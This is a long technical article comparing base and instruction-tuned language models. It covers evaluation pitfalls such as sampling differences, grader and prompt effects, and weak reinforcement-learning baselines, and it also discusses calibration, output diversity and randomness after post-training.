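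The sampling methods differed too. For base models, the team used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each attempt with a different first token. For tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0.05, a model nearly always picks the most probable token, so the 20 samples will often be nearly identical.

That matters a great deal for pass@20. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

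$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

For $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. If the attempts are identical, it stays at 10%. Real attempts fall in between, but the base models were much closer to the independent case. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left sampling tuned models the same way to future work, because they wanted to see whether the usual advantage of tuned models survives when base models get a stronger sampling strategy. That is a legitimate question, but the GSM8K gap can't show whether tuning damaged the models' reasoning.

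The same bias makes the results in favour of tuning more convincing. On Math-500, the tuned Llama3-3B scored 67.2% and its base checkpoint 29.0%, even though the base checkpoint's attempts were more varied. With a second grader, the scores were 64.2% and 33.6%. SmolLM-3B also gained more than 11 points with either grader. For these small models, post-training evidently added something that 20 different openings did not elicit from the base checkpoint, although practice on similar competition problems may explain part of the gain.

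For the mid-sized Qwen3 models, the conclusion on Math-500 depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points lower after tuning under the standard rule-based grader, but 0.8 points lower under Math-Verify, another automatic grader. Both graders scored the same outputs, but Math-Verify gave the tuned model 6.4 points more and the base model 3.6 points fewer. The hand checks show how formatting can affect the scores. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model and the answer key used different typesetting commands for the fraction. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the key had the letter in brackets.

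The grader also affects the results on Math-Perturb Hard. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 38 points lower on it than on Math-500 with the standard grader, but only 16 points lower with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that the gains from tuning are brittle. But they report these scores only for tuned models, so the base models' scores may have dropped just as much.

### The clinical results

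On MedCalc without examples, the base model scored higher in six pairs and the tuned model in two. Two of those six base results look wrong. The base rows for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, models from different developers, agree to two decimal places in six of the seven calculation categories, even though the two models were 30 points apart on GSM8K. Their overall scores, 61.89% and 62.08%, are also higher than the 70-billion-parameter base model's 51.67%. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the listed score of every other base model but lowered these two to about 45%. Elsewhere in the paper, the base row for Qwen3-0.6B with one example is identical in every category to the row for Qwen3-8B without examples. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake in the tables.

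Excluding the two 3-billion-parameter pairs, the base model led in four pairs by 6 to 12 points and trailed in two by 3 to 5. The pattern by category suggests that sampling explains part of the lead. Base models led in all eight pairs on risk scores and on diagnosis. Answers in these categories are often a small whole number, the sum of points on a clinical scale, so twenty varied guesses have a good chance of including the right one. On laboratory values, which usually require a formula, the tuned model led in three pairs, by 11 to 23 points.

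A single instruction can also greatly change a tuned model's score on MedCalc. The tuned Kimi K2 scored 70.1% with "Let's think step-by-step" added to the prompt and 38.0% without it. The base scores are identical under both prompts in all eight pairs, so any gap that widens between the two tables widens only because the tuned score fell.

### Base models with examples, tuned models without

In the GSM8K results, two versions of a model looked alike when the prompt included a few examples. This kind of likeness is the main finding of an older line of research, which began with a dispute about "emergent abilities", meaning tasks that large models solve far better than smaller ones without explicit training on them. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of these apparent abilities come from in-context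 learning, in which a base model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning then lets the model do much the same from an instruction alone, so an ability that seems to appear with scale may be in-context learning made easier to trigger. Lu and colleagues did not claim that models only recite what they have read, since extrapolating from examples goes beyond recall.

If that is right, a tuned model should do well on roughly the same tasks as its base checkpoint does with examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They did their own instruction tuning, which avoids having to guess what a commercial developer put into the training data. In total, they tuned 90 models from three base checkpoints (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B). The standard recipe used 20,000 training examples from 37 existing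 datasets, rewritten as instructions in the style of FLAN, an earlier collection from Google. On 21 tasks, they compared the tuned model without examples to the base checkpoint with and without examples.

These are some of the scores for Llama 2 13B, in percent. The tuned figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
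|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

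(GSM8K normally has open answers, for which chance would be near zero. The listed chance level of 25% suggests a different setup, so these GSM8K scores may not be comparable with those of other studies.)

The first five rows fit the prediction well. Without examples, the base model scores at or below chance on nearly all of them, and with examples it matches or slightly beats the tuned model. Neither version can track shuffled objects. On GSM8K, a tester who scored the base checkpoint without examples would have concluded that tuning gave the model most of its ability, but after adding examples would have concluded that tuning lowered its score by 7 points.

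Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that tuned models could not solve any task that base models cannot solve from examples. That holds for the out-of-domain tasks they had in mind, such as tracking shuffled objects, but not for SNLI and QNLI, the last two rows. On SNLI, the base model barely beat chance even with examples, while the tuned model scored 80.7%. The tuned model had been trained on SNLI and on datasets closely related to QNLI, though not on QNLI itself. It's also possible that a better prompt would have raised the base scores.

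A follow-up experiment varied how closely the tuning data resembled the test. On MNLI, another sentence-inference task, Llama 2 13B scored 37.6% after tuning on text generation alone and 51.2% after tuning on a wider range of tasks without any inference. Adding QNLI to that range raised the score to 56.5%, and adding MNLI itself raised it to 64.8%. The team notes that the overall trend was not statistically significant, because there were few test tasks. Still, scores rose as one would expect if tuning teaches specific tasks as well as the general habit of following instructions.

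The study's main statistic is a rank correlation between the scores of the different setups across tasks, which was significant for both model families. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks by score. It would be perfect even if tuning added 30 points to every score. The 21 tasks also use different metrics. A score of 30 is respectable in machine translation but may be chance on a multiple-choice task, so the scores of any two competent models would correlate to some extent, even unrelated ones. The task-by-task scores are better evidence, and they support the narrower conclusion that, for tasks far from the tuning data, giving the base model examples recovers most of what tuning provides.

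### How the prompt decides the winner

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also rewrote their SocialIQA prompt in increasingly pompous English. The plain version began with "Question:", and the most elaborate one asked for "profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". The base model with examples led the tuned model by 2.6 points on the plain prompt but trailed it by almost 5 on the most elaborate one. When the team translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, both models fell to about chance. A study that used only one of these prompts would have reported a base lead, a tuned lead or no ability at all for the same two models.

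For base models in particular, the choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method built for base checkpoints. For open questions, the prompt shows a few solved problems before the new one, each laid out as "Problem:" and "Solution:" with written-out reasoning and the final answer in a box. If the model begins to write another "Problem:", the program stops it so that an invented question can't interfere with extracting the answer. For multiple choice, the method scores the full text of each answer option, much like the cloze formulation in OLMES.

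The team tested each part of the open-question prompt separately. The results are averages over six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in logic, with one attempt per question.

| Base model | Chat-style instruction | Instruction plus examples | "Problem/Solution" layout alone | Layout plus examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
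| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

Given the instruction meant for tuned models, Llama-3.1-70B scores very poorly in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B scores almost seven times as high. With the method's own prompt, the difference shrinks to about 6 points. The Qwen base models handle the chat-style instruction far better than the others, possibly because their pretraining included a lot of instruction data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

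A better prompt could raise scores merely by making answers easier for the grading program to find. To check, Luan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B without requiring a particular format. On CMath, a set of Chinese school problems, the model scored 22.7% with the chat-style instruction and 53.9% with the new prompt under this lenient grading, close to the strict scores of 20.6% and 53.5%. The model therefore did solve more CMath problems with the new prompt. On CollegeMath, strict grading had missed more correct answers. The chat-style score rose from 2.9% to 9.9% under GPT-4o, still well below the new prompt's 24.4%.

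### Steadier base scores

Developers mostly score base checkpoints to make decisions about them, such as which data mix to use or which checkpoint to tune. For that purpose the order of the scores matters more than their level. Luan and colleagues measured order with Kendall's rank correlation. If $P$ of the possible pairs among $n$ models come out in the same order on two lists of scores, then

$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1,$$

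which is 1 when the orders agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

They compared six Llama base models with their tuned versions. On CMath, the original method ranked 11 of the 15 model pairs in the same order as the tuned scores ($\tau = 0.467$), and the new method ranked 14 correctly ($\tau = 0.867$). The average $\tau$ over six benchmarks rose from 0.41 with the original method to 0.78 with the new one.

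Those six models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so ordering them is fairly easy. The team also ran a harder test on 16 of its own small checkpoints, fine-tuning each in the same way. The better prompt raised the average $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.26, but on one benchmark, Chinese word problems from MGSM, $\tau$ dropped below zero. Even with that prompt, a base score was a poor guide to which of several similar checkpoints would give the best tuned model, at least on mathematics and logic.

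The method also made scores rise more consistently during pretraining. The correlation between score and training step rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.57 to 0.65 for a 2-billion-parameter one. For both models, the correlation got worse on Minerva Math, a hard benchmark on which models this small score very low. A steady rise helps someone monitoring a training run, but it doesn't establish what the score measures, because growing familiarity with the "Problem/Solution" layout would also produce one.

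### Wording, scoring rules and luck

Fine-tuning can change how much a model's score depends on the wording of a prompt, which makes a before-and-after comparison that uses a single prompt harder to interpret. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used ten paraphrases of one instruction to test models before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The task was to decide whether a passage answers a search query. The models were already instruction-tuned before this SFT, so the study did not test base checkpoints, but the same problem applies to any before-and-after test.

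Choi tested Qwen3-1.7B with ten wordings of the same instruction and scored how well it ranked passages on a scale from 0 to 1. Before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. SFT with one fixed instruction cut the standard deviation across the wordings, which Choi calls sensitivity, from 0.091 to 0.027. The apparent benefit of SFT therefore depends on which wording the tester uses. The score rose by 0.28 with the first wording but by only 0.07 with the seventh.

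Larger models depended less on wording before fine-tuning. At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity to wording fell slightly after training with a short instruction and rose slightly after training with a longer, more detailed one. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the two changes were distinguishable from each other. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, though the difference was not reliable, and Mistral-7B did not show it.

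The scoring rule can change such conclusions even when nearly every output is in the right format. On a product-search task, Choi scored Qwen3-8B both by the label it wrote and by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. Average accuracy was almost the same under both rules, and the model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time. When scored by written label, the model became more sensitive to wording after SFT (0.012 before, 0.014 or 0.017 after, depending on the training instruction). When scored by probability, its sensitivity stayed the same or fell (0.014 before, 0.012 or 0.014 after). These differences are very small, but someone who scored only written labels could have reported that SFT made the model less robust.

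Sometimes the grader fails outright for one version of a model. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues applied their standard recipe to Mistral 7B, the resulting model scored 25.4% on SNLI, below chance, while a version that they tuned to write its own examples first scored 88.8%. The program that matched outputs to options couldn't handle the lower-scoring model's answers, which tended to include extra text and sometimes listed every option with a tick emoji beside the chosen one. The team left these results out of part of its analysis.

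Scores also vary by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine tuned reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23, competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

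### Reinforcement learning papers with weak baselines

Most research on reinforcement learning reports its result as the improvement over the base model's score, so measuring that score too low inflates the result. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting models' scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with the developers' own figures or with standardised runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven, the starting score was well below what others had measured for the same model. In several, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when properly prompted.

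One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 28.8 points when the reward depended on correct answers and by 21.4 points when the reward was random. The paper put the starting score at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, and two other papers had found 64.8% and 63.6%. If the scores after training are right, the gain over a 64.3% baseline is about 13 points for correct rewards and 6 for random ones. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 16.4 points, more than half the gain from rewarding correctness, which also suggests that much of the improvement came from formatting.

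That correction is valid only if the baseline alone was wrong. A reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* objected in the comments that a better testing setup might add the same 15 points to the trained models, which would leave the gains unchanged. The post's authors agreed that all the models should be tested in one setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. The commenter concluded that the seven papers give too little evidence for their claims. That seems right, and it is a weaker conclusion than saying the claims are false.

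Chandak and colleagues argue that if a suitable prompt, a few examples, a better answer parser and the recommended temperature can raise the starting model's score as much as training does, the score isn't evidence that training improved the model's reasoning. This argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The fuller re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues supports their concern for some training methods but not others. Reinforcement learning produced little or no reliable improvement in models that had already learned from another model's reasoning traces. It did improve base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, though they often still scored below the developer's own tuned versions. The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up across benchmarks.

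The base model had the worse setup here, which made training look more powerful than it was. Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K test made the opposite error. It gave the base model the better sampling method and a more forgiving way to reach an answer, so tuning looked harmful.

### What a fair paired test holds fixed

Both models need the same problems, number of attempts, limit on output length and sampling method. If the sampling methods differ, a difference in pass@k may come from the sampling. A tester who uses a special sampling method on the base model should also use it on the tuned model, and test both with ordinary sampling as a control. Munjal and colleagues could have used those four scores to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of sampling.

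The tester can use a different prompt for each model, as long as they search equally hard for each model's best one. That means trying the same number of prompts and temperatures on each model, picking each model's best combination on a separate set of questions, and then running the real test once. Reporting every model's score with every prompt is even better, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the prompt. Solved examples should be available to both models, since in several of these studies the examples changed one version's score far more than the other's.

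The same grader should score both models' answers and accept any correct answer regardless of format. Adding a second grader and hand-checking a sample of both models' answers that were marked wrong would catch most of the failures described above. If the two graders' scores differ by 10 points, a 10-point gap between the models is weak evidence of a real difference.

Finally, the tester should compare the models problem by problem. Suppose the tuned model alone solves $t$ of $n$ problems, and the base model alone solves $b$ of them. The difference in score and its approximate standard error are

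$$d = \frac{t-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{t + b - \frac{(t-b)^2}{n}}.$$

The 0.8-point gap measured with Math-Verify for Qwen3-14B is four problems out of 500. If the base model alone solved 24 and the tuned model alone solved 20, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the gap could easily be chance. If the numbers were 84 and 80, the gap would be the same, but tuning would have changed the outcome on almost a third of the problems. To distinguish these cases, readers would need each model's output on every problem, which Chandak and colleagues urge future papers to release.

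## What answer probabilities show that answers do not

Most of the paired tests above counted right answers. A model also assigns a probability to every possible answer, and post-training can change those probabilities a lot without changing which answer is most likely.

The classic example, now old, comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the base checkpoint with the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, where the two can be compared fairly, the base checkpoint averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI also checked, on a subset of MMLU, how often the options that each model rated at a given probability were correct. The probabilities matched these frequencies closely for the base checkpoint but much less well after post-training, a difference that the exam averages don't show.

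### Confidence and calibration

In the photosynthesis example, the imaginary base checkpoint gave the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.18. If training raised each of these to the tenth power and rescaled the results to add up to one, they would become about 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.005. The model would still pick A and still be wrong, but it would give that answer a probability of 79% instead of 30%. Sharpening like this never changes which option comes first, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

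Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by probability, typically ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average probability. Zero is perfect.

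Suppose a base checkpoint answers 20 questions and gets 14 right, for an accuracy of 70%. It gives ten of its answers a probability of 55%, and six of those are right. It gives the other ten 85%, and eight are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. The tuned model gives the same 20 answers, so its accuracy is also 70%, but it gives the first ten a probability of 85% and the other ten 99%. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.22.

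A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that a model has knowledge. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a model which gives every case the average rate is calibrated by definition. For example, a model that put 25% on every option of four-option questions would have an ECE of zero. ECE is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

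### Why post-training narrows the probabilities

In pretraining, similar openings occur many times with different continuations, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows. SFT data usually contain one response per prompt. The loss on that example keeps falling as the response's probability approaches one, even though this leaves almost no probability for other good responses.

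For preference training, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derive the narrowing from a bias in the raters. The standard objective is to maximise the average reward $r$ while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Now suppose that raters respond to a response's true quality but also favour text that sounds typical, with strength $\alpha$:

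$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Among responses of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all and cancels, leaving the starting distribution raised to a power greater than one, as in the photosynthesis example. The most typical answer therefore gains probability when many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories.

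To check that the bias exists, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters still found the more typical response more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of the effect's direction but little evidence of its size, because the team fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

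Preference data also can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write poems, and scored how much the poems for each prompt differed in meaning. The base checkpoint's diversity was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that learn from pairs without a reward model. About 70% of the loss came before any preference training. (Some of the base checkpoint's diversity may be text that wandered off the subject.)

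Findings differ on which stage of post-training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The content of the data also matters. The same paper cites researchers who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Calibration in newer models

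The GPT-4 result has held up in several newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with the base checkpoint's plain prompt and again with its own chat template, which separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format.

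| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
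| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average. The chat template added only another 0.03 to ECE, so most of the increase came from the changed weights. The increase varied between developers, from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that how a model is post-trained matters more than whether it is post-trained at all.

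MMLU questions have one right answer, so a model that knew everything could be both certain and calibrated. Cruz and colleagues instead used records of 160,000 people from a US Census survey to ask models whether a person with ten given characteristics earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten characteristics can fall on either side of that line, so a calibrated model should often give a middling probability. The team took the probabilities the model gave to the two lettered options and averaged them over both orders of the options.

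Here the base checkpoints were also badly calibrated, but they were usually underconfident, while the tuned models were overconfident. The base checkpoints' probabilities clustered around 50%, while those of the tuned models were often near 0 or 100%. For Llama 3 70B, the base checkpoint's average confidence was 7 points below its accuracy, and the tuned model's was 22 points above. The base checkpoint had an ECE of 0.20 and the tuned model 0.27, compared with 0.03 for a simple logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million other records. Tuning improved the ECE of one model, Yi 34B, from 0.25 to 0.19.

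In the same study, the accuracy gain from tuning Mixtral 8x22B exaggerates, in the sense used earlier, what the model learned about income. The study also reports the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. The AUC was 0.85 both before and after tuning, so the tuned model was no better at telling the two groups apart. Accuracy still rose from 68% to 76%, because the tuned model's scores were distributed differently around the 50% cut-off.

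Most tuned models became better calibrated when Cruz and colleagues asked for the probability as a number. GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, although the tuned Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. The base Llama 3 70B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and base checkpoints, rather than tuned models, now tended to be overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for a percentage, and in their test the tuned models stayed worse than the base ones in all six pairs. Their question was harder in that the model had to rate each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones, and nothing forced the ratings to add up to 100%. Models also rated the same answer higher when it appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how they were asked. Stated confidence therefore depends partly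 on where the answer appears in the chat, which has nothing to do with the question.

Base and tuned models both do badly on some tasks. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses prompts whose numbers determine how likely each option should be. A crude rule that gives 70% probability to the option with the larger number beat every tuned model. The main comparison leaves out the base models because they put so little probability on any valid option. Chan and colleagues raised the same problem, that a tester can't grade a model's choice among the listed options when it gives them almost no probability.

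### A change in the order: Urdu grammar

Sharpening keeps the options in the same order, but post-training can also reorder them. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tests Urdu grammar with 5,696 pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical in each pair. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity, meaning that the sentence is more predictable to the model. The model writes nothing and needs no instructions, so this is one of the few tests that suit a base checkpoint without adaptation.

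| Gemma 3 size | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.7 | 71.5 |
| 4B | 88.1 | 78.9 |
| 12B | 92.7 | 85.9 |
| 27B | 92.4 | 86.8 |

The base version scored higher at every size, and Adeeba and colleagues report that the difference was significant for the three smaller models. At 27 billion parameters, accuracy hardly changed on honorific verb forms but fell from 84% to 56% on sentences such as "I liked this blog post", where Urdu requires a special form of "I". Guessing would give 50%. IBM's two Granite models also lost a few points overall after tuning, but both improved on honorifics.

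Adeeba and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may harm smaller models' grasp of syntax. Their results show that tuning changed which sentences these models assign high probability to, but they don't show whether the tuned models write worse Urdu. The test favours the base models because it uses bare sentences with no chat template, as in pretraining, and tuning has moved the other models away from that format. Running the test inside the template, or having Urdu speakers mark what each model writes, would help settle the question.

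### Choosing at random

Some tasks call for a spread of answers rather than a single right one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base checkpoints with four tuned versions of each. They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid replies from each model. Base and tuned models both gave 7 most often, but the tuned models gave it far more often, and their replies were roughly ten times further from an even spread.

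When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the numbers appeared more evenly overall, and some of the larger tuned models came closer to uniform than their base checkpoint did by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, as the base checkpoints' sequences did, but the tuned models' sequences most often contained none.

West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. Only an unpredictable player can do well against it. The table gives the share of rounds won minus the share lost, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

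| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In a contest for four-line poems, judges compared poems from the base checkpoint and two tuned models on four topics. The poem judged most original came from the base checkpoint on every topic. The tuned models wrote the poem judged most pleasant on every topic and the most liked poem on three, and the base checkpoint's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. This suggests that training on what people prefer won't necessarily produce what they find original, but four topics and five poems per model are thin evidence about creativity.

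A base checkpoint might do well in these games simply because it can't predict what comes next and so spreads its probability, which looks the same as following a request to be random. Asking for an uneven distribution can distinguish these two explanations. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked three pairs of models to draw from five stated distributions: an even spread over five options, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven spreads over five options. They measured the total variation distance between target and output, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 is a perfect match.

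The base checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.19 to 0.20, and their tuned versions averaged 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 (lower is better). Always giving the most probable option would average 0.54, the same as the tuned Qwen. Picking evenly among the options, regardless of the instructions, would average about 0.18, slightly better than any of the base checkpoints. On the two uneven five-way targets, the base checkpoints did little or no better than even picking. Only the Mistral and Qwen base checkpoints clearly followed the request, and only on the 70/30 split. Jang and colleagues say that base models are not reliable samplers. The base models' advantage on these tasks seems to come mostly from spreading their answers across the options, with little control over the proportions.

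Their evidence that post-training causes the collapse is stronger. For OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base checkpoint to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More pretraining alone did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 0.17 after trillions of further tokens, compared with 0.20 for its base checkpoint. The team also added different proportions of the tuning update to the base weights while keeping the prompt fixed. The full update raised the distance for Qwen2.5 from 0.20 to 0.46, and 125% of the update raised it to 0.52.

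Raising the temperature can't always undo the narrowing. In GPT-4o, the top two options sometimes differed by more than 14 in natural-log probability. A 70/30 split would then need a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues reply that much of the diversity remains in the tuned model and a different prompt can bring it out. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. It needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. On the Tülu model after DPO, it kept poem diversity at about 30%, two-thirds of the base checkpoint's level. Direct prompting kept less than a quarter of that level. Across the commercial and open models they tested on creative writing, verbalized sampling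 raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and an AI judge rated the poems about as good as those from other prompts.

The stated probabilities may not be what makes the outputs of verbalized sampling more diverse. People rated how much pairs of outputs differed on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a simple request for five jokes and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For poems, the probabilities did seem to help, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of them within 50 replies to the plain request and 84% with the probabilities added.

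So a tuned model's default behaviour understates the variety it can produce when well prompted. But prompting recovers only two-thirds of the base level, and items in a list are not independent draws, because the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the narrowing may come from the format itself.

Jang and colleagues tested a similar idea on 100 questions from US opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered as one invented respondent after another, the distance between its answers and the real results was 0.46. When it described the whole population's answers in one reply, the distance fell to 0.22. In a repeated test, 57% of the invented respondents gave the same answer to a question all 50 times. The survey result is better evidence than their test on the five stated distributions, because the prompt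 in that test already contained the distribution the model had to describe.

### Predicting what people do

Post-training that moves a model towards responses people approve of may make the model worse at predicting what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests this on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, using base and tuned models from 23 families. It scores each model by the correlation between its predictions and the human choices.

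| Game | Base better | Tuned better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |

The total of 213 to 22 is hard to attribute to chance, but its cause is less certain. Each model ran in its native format, plain text for base models and the chat template for tuned ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of weights and format. Predictions that bunch near 0 and 1 can also lower a correlation. Overconfidence could therefore produce part of the gap even if tuning had not damaged what the models had learned about human behaviour.

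*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* finds the opposite for a related kind of knowledge. It asks models about statistics on the US population, such as how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes. The correct distributions come from ten large public sources, including the Census and national health surveys. The team labelled the possible answers with letters, recorded the probability the model gave each letter, and averaged these probabilities over different orders of the answers.

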